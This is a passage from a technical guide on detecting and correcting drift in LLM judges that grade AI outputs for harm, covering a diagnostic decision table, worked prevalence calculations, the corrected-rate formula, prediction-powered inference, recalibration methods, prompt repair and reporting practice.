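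According to the same paper, a lasting fall in the share of texts that pass on the first attempt is a sign that the model writing them has got worse. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so this inference is reliable only while the human labels show that the judge is stable.

### A decision table

The table combines anchors, fresh labels and endpoint probes. "Steady" means that any change is within normal variation.

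| Anchors | Judge's error rates on fresh outputs | Endpoint probes | Likely cause | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | No alarm | Target system or its users changed | Treat the movement as real |
| Steady | Worse | No alarm | Judge fails on new kinds of output | Read the errors and find what they share |
| Moved | Worse | Alarm | New model version or serving change | Regrade stored outputs from before the alarm |
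| Moved | Worse | No alarm | Edited prompt or parser, or a model change the probes missed | Compare configurations and rerun the parser on stored replies |
| Moved | Steady | Either | Change mainly affects borderline cases, or there are too few fresh labels | Label more recent outputs |
| Steady | Steady | Alarm | Endpoint change with little effect on verdicts | Record the date and keep watching |
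| Steady | Worse | Alarm | Change that the anchors don't cover, or new outputs arriving at the same time | Regrade labelled outputs of the affected kind from before the alarm |

The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the judge stayed the same if the team checked only the model's name. Some endpoints also return a fingerprint (an identifying code) with every reply. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, describes checking this fingerprint on every call to a DeepSeek judge.

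The first row doesn't distinguish a change in the target system from a change in its users, who may have started to make more dangerous requests. The team can check by running the old and new versions of the system on the same prompts. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took stored conversations from its predecessor's traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results automatically. This holds the users' side fixed, but OpenAI cautions that both its traffic and its evaluation pipelines drift over time.

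### A worked case

Suppose a team grades 10,000 outputs a month. In January, the judge flagged 13.5% of them. A labelled random sample showed that 10% of outputs were harmful and that the judge had a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In June, the judge flags 20%. If its error rates have not changed, 17.6% of outputs are now harmful.

On the anchors, the judge flagged 93 of 110 harmful items in January and 92 in June. It flagged 20 of 220 harmless items in January and 22 in June. Both differences are within the noise floor, and the endpoint probes have detected no change. Under Li's rule, an evaluator would attribute the change in evaluation scores to the target system.

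The team then has people label 200 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs from June, chosen at random within each group:

| June outputs | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated total harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 flagged | 200 | 86 (43%) | 860 |
| 8,000 unflagged | 500 | 10 (2%) | 160 |

About 1,020 of the 10,000 outputs (10.2%) are harmful, with a 95% interval of roughly 8.5% to 12%. The target system is therefore about as harmful as it was in January. But the judge now flags about 1,140 of the 8,980 harmless outputs, so its false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 12.7%.

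This matches the second row of the table. The team should read the 114 false alarms in its sample. If, for example, 80 of them come from a role-play feature launched in May, that feature is the likely cause.

It is less clear whether the judge also misses more harm. Its estimated true-positive rate is 84%, but the sample contained only ten harmful outputs that the judge missed, so the real rate could be from about 75% to 92%. Labeling more unflagged outputs would narrow this range.

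### When the judge and the target system both change

If both monitors raise an alarm before the wait ends, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge, even if the target system has also got worse. Li intended this, because the output monitor can't be trusted once the judge has changed. In the stricter-prompt test on replies, the rule attributed the alarms to the judge in 53 of the 60 runs in which both the judge and the target system had changed. A team that investigated no further would have missed a real regression in each of those 53 runs.

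Regrading stored outputs can separate a change in the judge from a change in the system without new labels. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for long tasks, describes a case where this was necessary. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave a run 80.39% in March but was no longer available by July. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave the same stored run 77.27%. The outputs were identical, so the three-point drop must come from the new judge or from random variation between gradings. Without the regrade, the agent's July score would have looked about three points too low next to the March one.

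Rescoring stored outputs also works when changes in the judge and in the outputs cancel out. Suppose the flagged share is 13.5% in both January and June, but the June judge flags 11.5% of January's stored outputs. The change in the judge lowered the share by two points, and the change in outputs raised it by two.

This split shows how much of the movement comes from different outputs, but not whether those outputs are more harmful. If the judge grades them less accurately, part of that share is judge error. Measuring prevalence directly still requires fresh labels.

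### When the reviewers' standard changes

Fresh labels can also mislead. If June's reviewers are stricter than January's, the judge will seem to miss more harm while its scores on the frozen anchors stay the same. The same pattern would appear if the judge were failing on new outputs.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured such a change on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The study used 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Comparing each voter's later votes with their earlier ones showed a similar rise of 1.90 points a month, so new voters alone can't explain the increase.

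These volunteers judged general quality without a written policy, and their prompts changed over time. Trained safety reviewers may drift much less. Most of the drift was shared across models, which is the more useful result for a safety team. When Chen and colleagues used other models to estimate each month's shift and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

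A safety team can make the same correction using the old items in its reviewers' queue, provided they are a random sample of January's outputs. Suppose reviewers called 10% of these items harmful in January and 14% in June. If they also call 15% of June's new outputs harmful, only one point of the five-point rise comes from a change in the outputs.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for standardised monitoring of AI risks, attaches the policy version in force to every scored interaction to keep deliberate policy changes separate.

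A stricter standard can be justified if reviewers have learned to recognise harm they used to overlook. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting one figure under a fixed standard and another under the current one. In the example, prevalence under June's standard rose from 14% to 15%, and the January figure of 10% belongs to a different series.

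## Correcting the results and repairing the judge

When a team has confirmed that its judge changed, it has to deal with the figures the judge has already produced as well as with the judge itself. A practical order is:

1. Mark the period in which the judge's verdicts are suspect.
2. Have people label a random sample of outputs from that period, and compare the labels with the stored verdicts to estimate the judge's error rates at the time.
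3. Correct the affected figures, or withdraw those that the labels can't support.
4. Repair or replace the judge.
5. Restart the baseline with new runs on the anchors, new endpoint probes and a new e-process.

The second step needs the stored verdicts because a repaired judge's error rates don't apply to the verdicts it gave before the repair.

Because detection is delayed, the suspect period should start before the alarm, at the last check the judge passed, unless endpoint probes or the configuration log give a more exact date for the change. If the judge changed mid-month, the team should correct the results from before and after the change separately, since one pair of error rates can't describe both.

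### The corrected rate

Collecting the prevalence terms in the earlier formula for the flagged share gives

flagged share = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × prevalence

Solving for prevalence gives the corrected rate:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

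In the example where the flagged share fell from 13.5% to 11.5%, the false-positive rate stayed at 5%. The formula gives 6.5 / 85, or 7.6%, with the old true-positive rate of 90%, and 6.5 / 65, or 10%, with the current rate of 70%. A team that corrected the new figure with the old error rates would report that harm had fallen by about a quarter when it hadn't changed.

The error rates have to come from ordinary outputs. In the worked case above, the judge caught 93 of 110 harmful anchors in January and flagged 20 of 220 harmless ones. Correcting January's flagged share of 13.5% with those rates would give a prevalence of 5.8%, but the true figure was 10%. The estimate would be too low because the anchors were deliberately hard.

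Correcting the total doesn't correct the individual verdicts. If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the judge flags 70% of them, 300 harmful outputs remain unflagged after the correction. A team that needs to act on each harmful output, for example by contacting a user at risk, has to regrade the outputs from that period with a better judge.

### Why the correction can fail

The corrected rate has three sources of error: the sample of outputs the judge graded and the two estimated error rates. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula, which in safety terms is

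standard error = √[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/h₀ + π² × t(1 − t)/h₁] / (t − f)

Here s is the flagged share among n graded outputs, π is the corrected prevalence, t is the true-positive rate measured on h₁ harmful labels, and f is the false-positive rate measured on h₀ harmless ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples.)

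Suppose the judge with the 70% true-positive rate graded 10,000 outputs, and people labelled a random 330 of them and found 33 harmful. The corrected rate is 10% with a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives a range of plus or minus 4.3 points. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate and only a twentieth from estimating the flagged share, so having the judge grade more outputs would barely narrow that range.

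When harm is rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can badly distort the corrected prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 5.85% of outputs. If sampling error in the labelled data raises the estimated false-positive rate to 6%, the corrected prevalence is negative.

The division by t − f causes the worst failures because it magnifies errors when t and f are close. When t is 90% and f is 5%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the result by about 1.2 points, but when t is 30% and f is 20%, the same error moves it by 10 points.

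*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a case in which correcting a judge's results increased their error. Gemma 3 answered a set of biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 did. The judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates was only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points that wrongly indicated Gemma was clearly worse.

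On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models were close enough that chance could explain the difference. Applying the same correction to both models still produced an estimated gap of 8.9 points, with high confidence, when the models were almost exactly equal. Comparing two months carries the same risk, so each month needs its own error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

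If people have labelled a random sample of recent outputs, the share they call harmful is already an unbiased estimate of prevalence. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' monitor, starts from that estimate and uses the judge only to reduce its random error:

prevalence = human rate on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

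The term in brackets measures whether the labelled sample happened to contain more or fewer flagged outputs than usual. The weight λ sets how much this term adjusts the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

For example, people label 330 random outputs from June and call 36 of them (10.9%) harmful. The judge flagged 42 of the 330 (12.7%) but only 11.5% of all June outputs, so the share of harmful outputs is probably slightly higher in the sample than in June overall. With λ at 0.55, the estimate is 10.9% + 0.55 × (11.5% − 12.7%), or 10.2%, with an interval from about 7.5% to 13%.

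The table gives the approximate width of the 95% interval for three judges, assuming 330 random labels, 10,000 graded outputs and a prevalence of 10%:

| True-positive and false-positive rates | Corrected rate | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 5% | ±3.0 points | ±2.2 points | ±3.2 points |
| 70% and 5% | ±4.3 points | ±2.6 points | ±3.2 points |
| 30% and 20% | ±45 points | ±3.2 points | ±3.2 points |

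A team with the drifted judge in the second row would do better to ignore the judge than to use the corrected rate. This is common. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences, none was accurate enough for its corrected rate to beat the same number of human labels used directly. According to their analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time on each before the correction can beat direct use of the labels at any prevalence.

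PPI++ does not break down in this way, because λ, the weight it gives the judge's labels, shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, leaving only the estimate from human labels. In simulations, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found that PPI and a related estimator had less bias and more efficient intervals than the corrected rate.

But PPI needs labels from the period it describes. Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 2% while the judge keeps its true-positive rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 5%, so that it flags 6.7% of outputs. The corrected rate is 2%, even with error rates measured in January. PPI++ with January's labels starts from 10% and gives about 5.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the corrected rate for this reason. Their argument assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed, which is false after a confirmed change in the judge.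 Fresh labels and PPI++ are then the safer choice.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method for teams with few labels. They estimate prevalence and both error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. In the best cases, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, or by about 30% when they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence.

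If a release depends on the failure rate staying below a limit, the whole interval matters. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the PPI estimate in a test where the failure rate counts as too high unless the data show otherwise. June's 10.2% would not pass such a test against a 12% limit, because the true rate could easily be above 12%. If a published claim depends on a difference that the new interval can't confirm, the team should withdraw the claim and keep the interval.

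### Recalibrating the judge's confidence

The methods above correct totals. A team that also uses the judge's confidence, for example to decide which verdicts people should review, has to refit the relationship between the judge's scores and the human labels. There are three standard ways to do this.

Temperature scaling, as in Hu's study, divides all the log-odds by one number, T. With T at 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82% and one of 90% becomes 68%. A probability of 50% stays at 50%, so the verdicts don't change and the method can't correct a judge that consistently overstates or understates harm.

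Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, fits the same intercept and slope used to measure miscalibration, then replaces each of the judge's probabilities with the fitted value. If an update lowered the judge's log-odds by 0.5 on every output, an intercept of 0.5 would reverse the change exactly. Lowering the cutoff for a harmful verdict from 50% to 38% would also restore the old verdicts.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. Suppose people label 50 outputs in each of four score bands and find that 4%, 30%, 22% and 70% are harmful, from the lowest band to the highest. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 26% to both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this flexibility can correct errors that a single curve can't, but requires more labels to avoid fitting noise. In *Calibrate,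 Don't Curate* (2026), isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, as stated confidences usually do, and Platt scaling was the most robust default.

| Method | What it fits | Labels needed (rough guide) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | One number | A few dozen |
| Logistic recalibration | Two numbers | 100 to 200 |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase with many steps | Several hundred, with varied scores |

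These counts assume a reasonable number of harmful examples. At a prevalence of 1%, 200 random labels would include about two harmful examples. Clinical researchers face the same constraint. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) found in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* that refitting only the intercept and slope worked better than refitting the whole model when the data for each update included about 60 deaths.

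Even very few labels help if they come from the task the judge is now scoring. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections for eight small open judges on one type of task and applied them to another. Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the new task made it worse in 9%. However, the judges' average Brier score before correction was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence. Correction with the 16 labels lowered the average to about 0.24, which removed the extreme overconfidence but hardly made the judges' confidence informative.

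*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares more than a dozen methods for correcting judges that score on a five-point scale. The paper's own method replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile, and it reduced the average error by 31%. Across methods, stopping after 200 labels typically left a method's error 5% to 6% above its lowest, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Stopping rules based on the incoming data did worse than either fixed number.

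No method worked well on the one dataset where each item had its own scoring criteria. Safety teams should therefore fit a separate correction for each harm category that has enough labels. The best method may change as labels accumulate. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple linear correction was the better choice with 100 labelled pairs and a flexible one with 1,500.

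A correction fitted on one dataset can make calibration worse on others. Liu and colleagues chose each guard model's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the other benchmarks. The average calibration error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for the original Llama Guard, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge.

Recalibration also changes which outputs pass a fixed cutoff. After the fall in prevalence from 10% to 2%, logistic recalibration would correctly lower the confidence of positive verdicts from 67% to 27%. A program that flags everything above 50% would then stop flagging those outputs. Afrin and Shihab saw a similar effect when they accepted only answers with at least 50% confidence. After Platt scaling, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the cost of the decisions rose. A team should therefore choose its cutoff again after recalibrating.

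None of these methods can restore a ranking that drift has changed. Suppose the drifted judge gives a harmful story a score of 0.3 and a harmless role-play a score of 0.6. Every method above preserves the order of the scores or creates ties, so the story cannot end up above the role-play. Subasic and colleagues found a typical rank correlation with human scores of 0.494 both before and after correction. Zhang and Yang found that a single order-preserving map repaired the difference in average scores between judge versions but removed less than 8% of the disagreement on individual proposals.

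Correction can also push scores together near the end of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of LLM judges was stricter than the doctors. Isotonic regression on 330 human scores removed the difference but raised all the scores towards the maximum of 5, which left a smaller gap between good and mediocre diagnoses.

### Repairing the prompt

The best repair is often to restore the old prompt, parser or model snapshot. If that isn't possible, or the judge is failing on new kinds of output, the team can rewrite the prompt using recent human labels.

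In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop and colleagues tested how well software can repeatedly revise a judge's prompt. They used 600 German and English customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A judge predicted the average of the three ratings for a stream of 500 conversation turns. After items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, an optimiser could revise the judge's prompt using the human ratings seen so far. In the main experiment, the mix of ratings changed abruptly after item 214, so the judge graded about 50 items from the new mix before the next revision.

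The optimisers worked in different ways. One wrote twelve new scoring rubrics and kept the best, another searched for good examples to include, and SIMBA added both rules and examples. GEPA had a language model reflect on past mistakes and propose revisions. The table shows how much each method reduced the judge's average error compared with the original prompt, on streams that began with low ratings:

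| Judge | Method | Before the shift | Just after | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | New rubrics | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | GEPA, then examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SIMBA, then new rubrics | 58% | 7% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 | New rubrics | 59% | −11% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 40% | 40% | 32% |
| Gemma 4 | SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 51% |

New rubrics did very well before the shift but worse than the untouched prompt just after it. With GPT-5.4 nano, the average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points and then fell to 0.52, so the later revisions recovered about half the loss. The rubrics had probably become too specialised to the earlier conversations, although the experiment doesn't prove it. Examples helped less at first, but the shift hardly affected them.

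No method was best for both judges. Of 23 configurations, only two offered a good trade-off between error and token use for both, and using more tokens didn't reliably help. With Gemma 4, the largest version of SIMBA used 26 million tokens and did no better than the medium version, which used 19 million.

The timing of revisions also affected the error. Instead of following a fixed schedule, Kleinkop and colleagues tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over recent items passed a limit. With a window of 20 items and a strict limit, this reduced the overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for new rubrics. With a window of 50 and a looser limit, new rubrics did slightly worse than on the fixed schedule. Kleinkop and colleagues tested these rules only with GPT-5.4 nano and one type of stream.

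The experiment favoured the optimisers because a human rating arrived immediately after every item. Safety teams get far fewer labels, and they get them later. Averaging the three ratings can also give a very toxic reply a middling score, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a high true-positive rate.

Teams that revise prompts automatically are especially tempted to tune on the anchors, because these are already labelled. Suppose thirteen prompts each judge correctly 85% of the time, and a team keeps the one that scores highest on 100 anchors. If the prompts' errors are independent, that prompt will score about 91% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with every round of revision. The team should write prompts with one set of labels, choose between them with a second, and use the anchors only to set the baseline of the final version. It can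 then test the repair on a fresh random sample of current outputs.

### Joining the old and new series

A repaired or replaced judge starts a new series of results. The team can connect the new series to the old one in three ways, and the choice depends on what the team has kept.

If the old judge still runs, both judges can grade the same outputs for a month or so. It is tempting to measure the difference between their flagged shares and add it to all the old figures, but that difference depends on prevalence. Take an old judge with rates of 70% and 5% and a new one with rates of 90% and 4%:

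| Prevalence | Old judge flags | New judge flags | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11.5% | 12.6% | +1.1 points |
| 2% | 6.3% | 5.7% | −0.6 points |

An adjustment measured at one prevalence would have the wrong sign at the other. The team should instead estimate prevalence separately for each judge, using that judge's error rates or PPI, and then join the estimates. The team can check the method on the overlap period, where the two judges' prevalence estimates should agree within their margins of error.

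If the old judge is gone but the outputs remain, the new judge can regrade them. Regrading a random 1,000 outputs from each past month would give that month's flagged share to within about two percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that running a new judge on outputs people have already labelled gives its error rates without new labelling.

If the team kept neither, or if the definition of harm changed and nobody can relabel the old outputs, it has to start a new series. The chart should then show a gap between the old series and the new one.

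### What to report

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ends with a checklist for results that rely on an LLM judge. Adapted to an evaluation that runs for months, a report should include:

- the raw flagged share, the corrected figure and the method of correction
- the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, with intervals, the number of labels behind them and the dates of the outputs
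- what the margin of error covers, such as the sampling of outputs, the human labels and repeated runs of the judge
- whether the months or systems being compared share the same error rates, and the evidence that they can
- the judge's model version, settings, prompt and parser, and the date of every change to them
- the version of the labelling policy
- anchor results and all alarms, including those that turned out to be false
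- how the team joined any two series, and which earlier figures it corrected or withdrew

A short entry for the June example could read as follows. Estimated prevalence is 10.2% (95% interval 7.5% to 13%), using PPI++ with human labels for 330 randomly sampled outputs and 10,000 judge verdicts. The judge flagged 11.5% of outputs. In the labeled sample, it caught 25 of the 36 harmful outputs (69%, interval 53% to 82%) and flagged 17 of the 294 harmless ones (5.8%, interval 3.6% to 9.1%). The judge changed between January and June, so the drop in its flagged share from 13.5% to 11.5% is not evidence that the target system became safer.
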